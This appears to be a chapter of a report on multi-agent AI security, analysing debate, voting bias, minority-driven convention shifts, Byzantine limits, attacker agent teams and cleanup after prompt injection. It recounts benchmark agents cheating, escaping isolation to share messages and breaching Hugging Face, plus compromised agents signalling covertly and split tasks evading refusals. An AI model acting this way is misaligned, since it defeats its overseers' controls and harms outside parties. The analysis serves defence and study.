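In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, debate both helped and hurt. Compared with a single agent, it raised success in financial analysis from 35% to 61% and lowered it in crafting from 57% to 33%. A simple calculation shows why the same procedure can have opposite effects. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before the debate, *c* the share of wrong answers that the debate corrects, and *r* the share of right answers that agents abandon because someone talked them out of it. Afterwards, the share of right answers is

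*a*·(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)·*c*

Debate improves accuracy only if *a*, the share of answers that are right beforehand, is less than *c*/(*c* + *r*), where *c* is the share of wrong answers that debate corrects and *r* is the share of right answers that it spoils. If debate corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, the break-even point is 75%. Agents that start at 35% accuracy then rise to 51%, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%. More accurate agents benefit less because they have fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil.

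That fits the study's most robust finding, which is that teams of any kind bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. Kim and colleagues attribute this mainly to coordination overhead, and the real values of *c* and *r* surely vary with the model, so the calculation explains at most part of the finding. The finding suggests that a benefit measured with the weaker models of 2023 may since have shrunk or vanished on the same tasks.

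Debate helps only if agents are more likely to recognise a right answer than to be swayed by a wrong one. This is most likely when they can check the facts, for instance by opening the hotel's page or running the code. Agents that can only judge each other's arguments may settle on whichever answer sounds most confident. The agents must also make different mistakes, because a vote can't correct an error they all share. Using different models is an obvious way to achieve this, but there is little evidence that it works. In the study's few tests of mixed teams on web research, debate gained only 2 percentage points, and most of that seemed to come from the stronger model.

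The same conditions apply to an inspector or an orchestrator that reviews other agents' work. In the travel assistant, an orchestrator that reads only the web reader's summary can notice contradictions within the summary but can't check it against the page. To catch the false report of free cancellation, the orchestrator needs the page, or at least the passage about refunds.

An agent that reads the original page may be exposed to instructions planted in it. The two-agent design that Cheng and Tsao tested reduces that risk by keeping the original emails from the agent that can send messages, but that agent then can't check whether the summary it receives is accurate. To guard against both attacks and errors, an operator could add a checker that reads the original text, has no tools, and can report only whether the summary matches. An attacker might still trick the checker into approving a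 false summary, but could not use it to issue instructions.

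## How groups of agents strengthen bias and false agreement

A second agent can catch a mistake that only the first one makes. If most of the agents make the same mistake, combining their answers can make it more likely to appear in the final answer, which also looks more trustworthy because several agents support it. The same is true of bias, which here means a tendency to prefer some people or options without a good reason.

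### When a majority vote helps

Suppose five agents answer the same yes-or-no question, and the system adopts the majority's answer. If each agent is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If all five always err together, their votes contain no more information than one vote, and the majority is right only 70% of the time. If errors are independent but each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 31.7% of the time, which is worse than a single agent.

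Voting amplifies whatever most of the agents lean towards. If agents choose independently between two equally good job applicants and each picks the younger one 60% of the time, a majority of five picks the younger one 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so about 98% of the time, although no single agent has become more biased. Self-consistency, which takes the most common of many answers from one agent, would have much the same effect with 101 answers, so the amplification doesn't require several agents.

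Good average accuracy doesn't rule the problem out. In another invented example, 60% of questions are easy, and each agent gets them right 90% of the time. The other 40% are misleading, and each agent gets them right only 40% of the time. Each agent is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right only 72% of the time instead of 83.7%, because it does worse than one agent on the misleading questions. A majority of 101 gets nearly all of the easy questions right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, for a total of about 61%, which is lower than the 70% for a single agent.

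Shared errors also make agreement less informative. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and five independent agents with 70% accuracy all answer yes, the odds that yes is correct are about 69 to 1. If the five always err together, the odds are only 7 to 3. Someone who sees a unanimous vote can't tell which case applies without knowing how the agents reached their answers.

### Why agents make the same mistakes

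Yang and colleagues point out that agents that share a model, prompt or sources of evidence can give correlated answers without colluding. Five copies of one model that read the same misleading hotel page will probably misread it in the same way.

Using several models from the same developer might not reduce bias much. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, gave 18 models from six developers short passages with blanks to fill in. The models' choices revealed tendencies such as deferring to authority or telling users what they want to hear. Five developers with complete results ranked in a fairly consistent order across 14 tendencies that count as faults, with agreement of 0.53 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

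However, models from the same developer differed from each other about as much as the developers did. One small Llama model also accounted for much of Meta's poor ranking. The study measured average tendencies, so it doesn't show whether two models get the same questions wrong, which is what matters for a vote. Its results give some reason to suspect that one developer's models share errors, but they don't show how much accuracy a group would gain from using models from several developers.

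### Preferences that harden along a chain

Agents can also influence each other before they answer. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) tested whether this influence strengthens preferences based on age, gender and race.

Li and colleagues adapted 70 scenarios from Discrim-Eval, an Anthropic benchmark of yes-or-no questions about one person, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. Modern models tend to say yes to such questions whoever the person is. The researchers instead described three people of different ages, genders and races in otherwise similar circumstances, and asked which one to prioritise. Each agent assigned a probability to each person and gave a reason, which later agents could read.

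The main measure of bias was the *Gini coefficient*, a standard way to quantify inequality. With three options and the paper's method, it equals two thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities an agent assigns. For example, an agent that answers 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 scores 0.07, and one that answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.4. The table converts the average scores for the first and last agents in each design back into gaps, in percentage points.

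| Design | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of four identical agents | 12 → 16 | 20 → 28 | 40 → 58 | 22 → 18 |
| Chain of four professions, such as doctor and lawyer | 11 → 15 | 21 → 25 | 37 → 52 | 23 → 20 |
| Chain of judge, analyst, critic and summariser | 9 → 18 | 17 → 22 | 41 → 46 | 12 → 19 |
| Chain mixing professions and functions | 10 → 19 | 16 → 30 | 42 → 59 | 11 → 19 |
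| Seven agents that branch and merge twice | 10 → 23 | 18 → 35 | 42 → 55 | 11 → 17 |
| Six agents in parallel lines | 11 → 22 | 19 → 29 | 42 → 43 | 14 → 21 |
| Six agents in fully connected layers | 10 → 21 | 18 → 28 | 39 → 42 | 14 → 20 |

Li and colleagues tested eight models in these seven designs, and the gap grew in 54 of the 56 combinations; both exceptions involved Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agents' roles also mattered. With DeepSeek-V3, the critic narrowed the gap from 22 points to 14, and the summariser then widened it back to 22. In designs that end with a summariser, some of the increase may therefore come from that agent's instructions rather than its place in the sequence.

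To test the effect of depth, they linked four of the fully connected groups in a row. The gap grew from 10 to 24 points with GPT-4o and from 21 to 54 with GLM-4v. Depending on the model, half to three quarters of the increase came in the first group, so preferences mostly levelled off afterwards. In separate tests with two DeepSeek models, preferences strengthened more when each agent saw the reasoning of all earlier agents than when it saw only the previous agent's.

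Mixing models didn't stop bias from growing. By the last stage, the Gini coefficient had reached 2.04 times its starting value with GPT-4o-mini alone, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 alone and 1.44 times with a mix of the two. These ratios make DeepSeek-R1 look safer than it was, because its first agent already had much stronger preferences than GPT-4o-mini's.

### Firmer preferences or different decisions?

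The Gini coefficient counts any departure from equal probabilities as bias. But in one scenario the candidates for a kidney are 50, 80 and 90 years old, and age could affect how long each would benefit. The agents' prompts also included explicit instructions to consider age, race and gender. A model that prefers the 50-year-old under these conditions might not discriminate in an ordinary conversation.

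Stronger preferences also don't necessarily change who gets the kidney. The paper prints the answers of all four agents for five runs, and in each run the last agent favoured the same person as the first. If the system chose the person with the highest probability, one agent would have made the same decisions as all four in those runs. The stronger preference would matter if the system chose at random according to the probabilities, acted only above some level of confidence, or showed that confidence to a human decision-maker.

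In one test, Li and colleagues examined the final choices of a chain of four DeepSeek-V3 agents, which tended to favour younger people, women and Black people. But they didn't report the same count for the first agent, so the result doesn't show that the chain changed the choices. They also didn't ask a single agent to reconsider its own answer three times. The experiment is good evidence that rereading earlier reasoning usually strengthens a model's preferences, but much weaker evidence that groups make more biased decisions than one agent with the same number of steps.

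The same distinction applies to the paper's most striking example, a visa scenario run on a version of Google's Gemini (the paper names both 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro). Li and colleagues added a sentence that they describe as neutral: "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society." Without the sentence, the system gave the youngest applicant, aged 40, a probability of 0.4. With it, the first agent gave 0.6, and the next three gave 0.7.

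Two thirds of that increase had therefore happened before any agent read another's answer. The later agents also read the added sentence, so their 0.7 may partly reflect that sentence rather than the first agent's reasoning. A statement in favour of the young is also hardly neutral in a prompt that asks agents to consider age. This one example shows how an attacker might tilt a decision with a document that contains no instruction, but most of the effect would have occurred with a single agent.

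### Conventions that no agent chose

A group can also develop a preference that its members don't show on their own. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), a preprint of work published in *Science Advances* in 2025, studied this with the *naming game*. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter without seeing the other's choice. They gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few rounds but doesn't know that it belongs to a larger group.

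Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds per agent. If A was available, the groups always chose it, because individual agents already strongly preferred it. In games with only two letters, such as Q and M, agents with no memory of earlier rounds chose each about equally often, yet the groups settled on one much more often than the other.

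The results for Llama 3.1 70B show how this happens. In its first round, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. A bias toward M appeared after two failed rounds. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next only 45% of the time. M therefore gained a small advantage, which grew as more agents met partners who used it.

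So the agents were neutral only when they had no history. A developer could have found the biased responses by testing one agent with invented memories, but would have needed to know which memories the group was likely to produce. This is close to a composition effect, since the preference appears once agents interact and an ordinary test of a single agent doesn't reveal it.

Critics argued that the behaviour could equally come from what the models had learned in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that the collective bias and the results with committed minorities, described below, are evidence that the agents were doing more than repeating a familiar game. For security, the origin of the behaviour matters less than whether it occurs. But the letters were arbitrary, so the experiment doesn't show that neutral agents would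 develop a bias against a group of people.

### How small a minority can change a convention

Ashery and colleagues then started with groups that had already agreed on a letter and added *committed* agents that always played the other one. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone else could be as low as 2% with Llama 3 70B, which is a single agent in the group of 48, and as high as 67% with Llama 2 70B. One convention among Llama 3.1 70B agents was so weak that the group abandoned it without any committed agents.

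Experiments with people have given a more stable threshold. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes a study by Centola and colleagues in which 194 people in ten groups played a similar game, with bots making up 15% to 35% of each group. When bots made up less than 25% of a group, only a small minority of people switched.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiments with AI agents to four other open models and used equations to estimate the thresholds for very large groups. In one population of DeepSeek agents, a committed 3% could replace one convention with another, but reversing the change took more than 63%. An operator who measures how well a convention resists one alternative therefore learns little about how well it resists others.

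They also found that attackers can sometimes save effort by moving the group to an intermediate convention first, though fewer than 10% of routes with one intermediate step needed less total commitment than the direct route. In one example with Qwen agents, a committed minority of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting a third convention before switching to their target, while a direct attack needed 17%. If the minority promoted the third convention for too long, the group settled on that one instead.

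These games make agents unusually easy to sway. No letter is better than any other, so agents have no reason to resist except habit. They also all run on the same model and meet at random. Flint and colleagues suggest prices as a more realistic case, because automated sellers can settle on any of many price levels. An agent that can check a hotel's cancellation terms has a reason to ignore other agents, so the games don't show that one dissenter in 48 could persuade a group of such agents that the terms are different.

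Who talks to whom also affects the opinions agents form. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents that chose their own contacts while discussing politics formed opposing camps. When the researchers imposed a random or fixed network, one camp's opinions came to dominate.

### Do larger models defer more?

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, a position paper from May, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that more capable models are worse at noticing each other's mistakes. They think larger models write more persuasive reasons, so later agents become less likely to challenge earlier ones.

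Researchers invented 5,760 loan applications and had four agents decide on each: a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In one design, the agents worked in sequence, each reading all the earlier judgments, and the researchers varied the order. In another, the four judged independently and a fifth model combined their recommendations.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, the agents in a sequence agreed about 90% of the time, and the error correction rate was 20%. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, agreement exceeded 99.9% and error correction fell below 0.1%. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the first agent's judgment passes through the rest of the sequence.

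High agreement alone doesn't prove that the agents influenced each other, because copies of a model might judge the applications alike without reading each other's answers. Comparing agreement in a sequence with agreement among independent agents would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include that comparison. The effect of changing the order is more convincing evidence of influence. With the same applications and agents, approval rates were lowest when the risk manager went first and highest when the data scientist did.

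That effect was weaker in the larger models, however:

| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | about 21 points |

These ranges come from the paper's appendix, and the main text gives narrower ones. According to the main text, the effect of order strengthens with scale, but the appendix contradicts this. Larger models also did better when the agents judged independently. With the 3B model, the system approved about 98% of all applicants, including 95% of those with low credit scores. With Llama 3.1 70B, it approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores, so it still distinguished between the two groups.

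Other research also suggests that larger models don't always defer more. In *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, pairs of agents discussed a topic, and smaller or less capable models appeared to change their opinions more. Bosnjakovic found that newer models from four developers were less inclined to flatter or defer than their predecessors. Neither study measured error correction, so they don't refute the claim, but none of the models Bajaj and colleagues used was close to today's strongest.

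Their case that the order in which agents speak matters is stronger than their case about scale. An attacker who can choose which agent speaks first, or compromise that agent, may change many decisions without touching the other agents. Risk-manager agents also refused 23% more applications when an earlier agent used a hedged phrase such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" than when it gave the same data in neutral wording.

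### What an attacker gains from a vote

In the first voting example, five independent agents, each 70% accurate, reached the right answer 83.7% of the time. If an attacker controls one of the five and makes it always vote for the wrong answer, the majority is right only 65.2% of the time, which is worse than using one honest agent. If the attacker controls two, the majority is right 34.3% of the time, because all three honest agents must be right.

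An attacker doesn't need a majority, since some honest agents will be wrong anyway. In a large group whose honest members are each right with probability *p*, the majority is wrong about half the time once the malicious share reaches 1 − 1/(2*p*). That is 29% if *p* is 0.7 and 44% if *p* is 0.9. These figures assume that the honest agents vote without hearing from the malicious ones. If they talk first, the attacker can also try to persuade them. *Who Does What?* quotes a finding by Choi and colleagues that agents tend to side with the larger group or with more intelligent agents.

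An attacker may be able to mislead a group without lying. Yang and colleagues cite work in which individually true reports led a group to a false conclusion. They also describe compromised agents that coordinate through hidden signals in ordinary-looking messages, so their votes appear independent. A filter that checks each message for falsehoods or instructions would miss both tactics.

Controlling a source that all the agents use can be even more effective than controlling agents. If five agents check a hotel by reading the same fake reviews, they may all recommend it even though none of them is malicious. A single agent could fall for the same reviews, so the bad recommendation is an effect inherited from single-agent systems. The group adds a unanimous vote, which may persuade the customer or a supervising agent to skip further checks.

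### The one-third bound

Computer scientists have long studied how a group can reach agreement when some members are faulty. *Byzantine fault tolerance* is the ability to do so even if the faulty members lie, collude or tell different members different things. It classically requires that fewer than a third of the members are faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two faulty members but not three.

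A group of seven can tolerate two faulty members but not three, because faulty members can stay silent as well as give false answers. If two may be faulty, the group can't safely wait for more than five answers, because two might never come. But the two missing answers might belong to honest members who are merely slow, in which case two of the five that arrived could be false. The three honest answers would still outnumber them. If three may be faulty, the group can wait for only four answers, and three of those could be false.

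The proof allows faulty members to work together, so it doesn't require faults to be independent. But an operator who relies on the bound has to believe that fewer than a third of the members will be faulty, and that belief usually depends on independence. If each of seven agents has a 5% chance of being compromised, and these events are independent, the chance that three or more are compromised is about 0.4%. If all seven run on the same model and one attack works on all of them, the chance is 5%.

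The bound also concerns whether the agents agree, not whether they are right. If all seven agents are honest but share a false belief, the protocol can work as designed and they will agree on the wrong answer. Counting every mistaken agent as faulty doesn't restore the guarantee, because a shared error then makes far more than a third of the group faulty at once.

Fixed membership matters because the limit on malicious agents is a fraction of the group. Two malicious agents among seven are within the limit, but if one of them can create a third, three among eight exceed it. Yang and colleagues note that when agents can join or create others during a task, a claim to withstand some fraction of malicious members is incomplete without rules for who counts as a member.

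Finally, the guarantee applies only if honest members follow the protocol. In the naming game, a single committed agent among 48, far below the one-third limit, could change a convention because the honest agents adjusted their choices to the ones they encountered. An operator can prevent that kind of influence by having agents vote before they see each other's votes and using ordinary software to count them. Agents that share a flaw or a poisoned source will still make the same mistakes.

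## What attackers gain by running many agents

Attackers can also run their own teams of agents. With more agents, a team could make more attempts in the same time, divide the work, and share what its agents discover. Only dividing the work and sharing discoveries depend on agents affecting one another.

### More attempts

Suppose a criminal's agent has a 2% chance of breaking into any given hotel's booking server. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

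1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.02, an attacker who tries a hundred hotels has an 86.7% chance of at least one success. The chance is the same whether a hundred agents try one hotel each without exchanging messages or one agent tries the hotels one after another, and the computing costs about the same.

The hundred agents do finish sooner. If an attempt takes an hour, they need an hour, while one agent needs just over four days. This matters if the hotels can react in the meantime. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that gets the attacker shut out everywhere, and a 97% chance of neither. One agent working through the list then has a 63.5% chance of getting in before an alarm stops it. A hundred agents that finish before anyone can respond still have an 86.7% chance. So running agents in parallel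 can give an attacker a better chance than running one repeatedly, even if the agents never communicate.

Attacking with many agents at once can also make logging and other defensive tools slow down or fail, according to a warning from security chiefs relayed in Fastly's *Defending Against ARTEX and Agentic Offensive Frameworks*. Fastly sells protection against such traffic, so it has a commercial interest in the warning, but the problem is plausible and doesn't require the agents to cooperate.

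The formula can badly overstate the gain when all the agents attack the same target. Suppose that 2% of hotels have a flaw the agent always finds, and the rest have none that it can find. A hundred agents sent against one hotel then succeed 2% of the time, the same as one agent. If each agent attacks a different hotel, the chance of at least one success is still 86.7%. Running many agents therefore helps a criminal who will settle for any victim much more than a spy who wants a particular one. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) quotes a similar observation by the security company TrendAI about recent attacks in Japan: "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". TrendAI thought the change was that attackers could try thousands of doors at once.

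### Divided work and shared discoveries

One agent can scan servers, then write attack code, then sort the stolen data. Giving these jobs to separate agents helps an attacker if the jobs can run at the same time, if specialised instructions make each agent better at its job, or if the task is too long for one agent to keep track of. Dividing the work may also get around a model's refusals, since some models in experiments by Hagag and colleagues completed harmful tasks more often when the work was split up.

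Sharing discoveries can make a much larger difference. Suppose a break-in takes three steps, and each of a hundred agents gets one try at each step, with a 2% chance of success. If the agents work alone, one of them has to complete all three steps itself. Each agent has a 0.02³ chance of doing so, or 8 in a million, and the whole group has a chance of about 0.08%. If any agent that solves a step shares the solution so that they can all go on to the next, the group has an 86.7% chance of solving each step and a 65% chance of completing all three.

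But a single agent that keeps notes and tries each step up to a hundred times also has a 65% chance. The gain comes from keeping what earlier attempts found, and messages between agents are only one way to do that. The target system itself can also preserve earlier progress. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which one model built on the progress a different model had already made on a system, which saved time and money.

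Real attackers combine these methods. CyberScoop describes an Anthropic threat report in which Chinese-speaking operators ran "agent swarms", where a lead agent divided work among parallel subagents. The operators also kept a memory of the campaign between sessions. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in a month. It isn't clear how many of these were real flaws, or how many a single agent with the same memory would have found.

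### Testing at equal cost

A fair test would give every setup the same targets, tools, human help and total computing budget. It would need three setups:

- one agent that has the whole budget and keeps notes;
- many agents that cannot communicate;
- the same number of agents with a channel between them.

The difference between the second and third setups measures what interaction adds. Comparing the first with the third shows whether an attacker should use a team. The test should count confirmed break-ins and record both time and cost, because a team could be faster even if it achieves no more break-ins per dollar.

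Messages between agents use up budget that could go to more attempts. Suppose a team spends a fifth of its budget on communication, leaving enough for 80 attempts instead of 100. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the team's chance of at least one success drops from 86.7% to 80.1%. Communication improves the team's overall chance only if it raises the success rate of the remaining attempts above about 2.5%. That increase is easy to achieve if agents share working methods, but hard if they mostly send each other progress reports.

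In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Kang and colleagues reported that a planning agent with several specialists exploited real software flaws more often than a lone agent when neither had a description of the flaw. The agents ran on GPT-4, so the result is mainly of historical interest. A current model might manage without the specialists or make better use of them.

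In the equal-budget experiments by Kim and colleagues, which tested ordinary work rather than attacks, teams of agents did well when the parts of a task were separate and badly when each step depended on the last. Hacking involves both kinds of work. Checking a thousand servers for a known flaw divides easily, but moving through one company's network means keeping track of which accounts and machines the attacker already controls. If the same pattern holds for attacks, teams should help more with finding victims than with exploiting each one.

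### Four documented cases

The best-known real cases differ in who investigated them. Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign among users of its own model, Claude, and disclosed it in November 2025. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked inside OpenAI to examine how its agents had breached Hugging Face. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In the other two cases, security companies found the attackers' servers. Acronis (2026) named one operation BOSSAI, which Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* describes in more detail, and TrendAI analysed the other, which used a tool called CyberStrikeAI.

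| Case | Agents | Communication between agents | What people did | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Several | Not clear | Chose targets, set strategy, approved key steps | About 30 organisations targeted, a few breached |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | About 1,200 in contact, about 700 in the attack | Over 70,000 messages and files | Started the tests but didn't order the attack | One company breached |
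| BOSSAI, reported November 2026 | 12 | None directly | One operator assigned and coordinated the work | Hundreds of organisations targeted in 11 countries, several breached |
| CyberStrikeAI, October 2026 | 44 | Work divided among agents, messages not described | Not clear | At least 19 organisations checked for weaknesses |

Anthropic attributed the espionage campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The targets included large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. AI did an estimated 80–90% of the work. According to ThreatDown, a security vendor, people chose the targets and stepped in for strategic decisions, while several agents running on Claude Code (Anthropic's programming tool) did nearly all the scanning, break-ins and data handling.

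Anthropic called the operation the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. This describes how little people did, and would be equally true if one agent had done everything. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* says the operation's actual impact is unknown.

The Hugging Face case is the only one of the four with detailed evidence that agents helped each other. OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, on the ExploitGym benchmark. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and some of the agents given them began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but these found a way to exchange messages. More than 50 agents joined within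 a few hours.

The attack grew out of the agents' efforts to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials it had found exposed on the internet. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return data they shouldn't have. Another agent reproduced this and posted the method, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to build on it. That afternoon, one of these agents got its own code to run on the servers.

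The sequence looks much like the three-step calculation, in which each agent starts from the best result so far. But hundreds of agents were also attempting the last step at the same time, and Wijk and colleagues cannot separate the two effects. The breach may not have required all 700 attackers, since a few agents made the crucial discoveries.

The agents also divided the work. One agent, which joined about ten hours after the board began, gave out roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents developed conventions for claiming and stopping jobs, though they still duplicated work and came into conflict.

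Some experiments would have made little sense for an agent working alone. Agents volunteered to break their own targets to test whether a method of cheating worked, even though this would probably ruin their chance of passing. Others arranged for the group to receive information about the scorer after they had submitted their answers and stopped running. A lone agent can't learn from what happens after its run ends, but a series of separate runs could if they all wrote to the same notebook, so even these experiments depend on a record that outlasts each agent.

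Wijk and colleagues judge that a single agent of similar ability, even one running for a very long time, probably couldn't have reached several of the group's milestones. They didn't test this, and they say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

There is good reason to take the second possibility seriously. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they didn't rely on this method, because they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. The message board spread this belief as effectively as it spread working methods. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, though, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the flags alone would have been enough. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat the supposed check, and by the end of the period studied they hadn't found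 a general way to do it.

The investigators had unusually good access, with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment from OpenAI but used its models for free. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are better treated as estimates.

Acronis found the BOSSAI operation through a misconfigured server that held more than 90,000 files, including logs, chat histories and victims' data. The operator used separate agents to write code, scan websites and carry out attacks. Acronis describes the agents as "working together", but Cybernews reports that they didn't interact and that the operator was the link between them. This was in effect a star arrangement with a person as the orchestrator.

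The operator still benefited somewhat from shared discoveries. According to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026), reusable instructions carried procedures and details about targets from one campaign to the next. Sharing discoveries this way is much slower than using a message board, but one person can do it with ordinary files.

BOSSAI's results suggest that its agents searched widely but rarely succeeded. In Thailand, they found 489 targets across 45 universities and took data from three. They also collected about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico and obtained case records from Taipei's emergency services. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to take part in the attacks, so the operator had to use weaker models on rented hardware. These models made many mistakes. An attacker can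 make up for some mistakes by trying more targets, but running twelve agents on the same weak model doesn't remove that model's limits.

CyberStrikeAI is an open-source tool built for security testing. The attackers used it to divide the work among 44 agents, whose tasks ranged from finding weaknesses to stealing data and writing reports. The tool checked 19 identified organisations for weaknesses, but did not necessarily break into them. Each organisation had a report in the same format and an index of evidence, which TrendAI took as a sign that the platform ran a structured process. TrendAI couldn't tell which models the agents used.

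The number of agents is by itself a poor measure of what an attacker gains from them. A tool can have 44 agents because it needs 44 kinds of expertise, or because its developer gave every small job a separate prompt. If the agents ran one after another and each passed its results to the next, a single agent with 44 sets of instructions might have done much the same work.

### How much of the scale comes from having a team?

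In all of these cases except Hugging Face, a few people quickly reached many organisations. This is good evidence that AI agents reduce the labour an attack requires. It's much weaker evidence that attackers need several agents working together, because some attackers have reached a similar number of organisations without them.

A few months before the espionage campaign, a criminal used Claude Code against 17 organisations in one month. ThreatDown describes that attacker as closely supervising the AI, which gathered information, collected passwords, analysed data and wrote ransom notes. The espionage campaign targeted almost twice as many organisations but breached only a few. This comparison doesn't suggest that more agents led to more victims, though it is very rough because the first attacker wanted ransoms and the later one wanted secrets from well-defended organisations.

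TrendAI also studied 200 session logs from a Russian-speaking criminal who worked through an AI agent for about a month in 2026. The criminal used AI to run a network of hijacked computers, crack passwords, break into online shops and plan a phone fraud against elderly people. The agent suggested improvements 59 times without being asked. So one person with one agent can already cover several criminal specialities, even though the need for different specialities is the usual argument for dividing work among several agents.

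TrendAI's other findings in Japan support the same conclusion. In a second operation, a person led the attack and used a language model to help with planning and tools. That attacker stole land records, Windows credentials and email data, in one case from a server that still had its default password. A third attacker used AI only to write tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026. The Hacker News reports no evidence that the same people were behind these operations and the one with 44 agents.

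For some large attacks, even the number of agents is unknown. Dozens of Japanese companies reported unauthorised access or data breaches in the autumn of 2026, and investigators linked some of the attacks to ARTEX, another AI tool made for security testing. The Korea Times' *Chinese AI tool behind cyberattacks in Japan* (2026) reports that investigators found six servers, roughly grouped by the industry they attacked, such as finance or logistics. Splitting targets by industry lets an attacker cover more at once, but it doesn't require the servers to exchange anything. Fastly cites an FBI notice that describes ARTEX intrusions reaching privileged access in under three hours, but a fast single agent could do that too.

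The cases are also a poor guide to how common such attacks are or how often they succeed. Acronis and TrendAI learned of their cases because attackers had left servers exposed, and more careful attackers may work differently. Anthropic can observe only the people who use its models. Companies that sell security products have a commercial reason to publicise the most striking examples, though this doesn't make their evidence false.

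OpenAI could learn more from the Hugging Face case by running the same models on the same tasks in a secure environment, once with a message board and once without. The tests in July launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never joined the board, but comparing those with the 1,200 that did wouldn't reliably show the board's effect. The agents that joined usually had impossible tasks, so they already had more reason to cheat. For BOSSAI, the useful comparison would be with one agent that had all twelve sets of tools and the same operator.

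### Influence campaigns

Some researchers expect teams of agents to be useful for propaganda as well. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) that coordinated AI personas could join online communities and create a false impression of public agreement.

The observed cases are more modest. In 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than a hundred fake social media accounts and to decide when each should comment on, like or share a post. Running that many accounts doesn't require a hundred agents, because one agent can write under all the names and readers would see the same posts. The number of accounts also doesn't show how many people changed their minds.

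## Why a compromised multi-agent system is harder to clean up

Securing multi-agent systems involves three jobs. *Prevention* keeps an attack from taking hold. *Containment* limits how far it spreads once an agent is compromised. *Recovery* removes the planted content and its effects so the agents can safely go back to work. A defence that works well for one job may be useless for another. A filter on incoming web pages can help prevent an attack, but it can't remove an instruction that an agent has already saved.

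### What stays behind

Suppose the travel assistant has obeyed the hidden note about a "verification desk", and the operator then finds the hotel's page and blocks it. By then, the orchestrator may have saved a rule that Lisbon hotels need the guest's itinerary in advance. The email agent may have added the desk to the address book, and a scheduled task may send the desk an update every Monday. If the orchestrator created a new agent for Portuguese bookings, that agent may have started with a copy of the rule. All of this would keep working with the page blocked, and if the orchestrator wrote the rule in its own words, the rule may not mention the hotel.

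Each of these needs a different repair. The operator can delete a rule or a scheduled task. If an attacker has read a password, deleting every copy isn't enough, and the operator has to revoke it and issue a new one. The operator can't recall a sent email by changing the agents. Restoring a backup avoids the search for copies, but the operator has to know when the attack began, and loses the legitimate bookings made since then.

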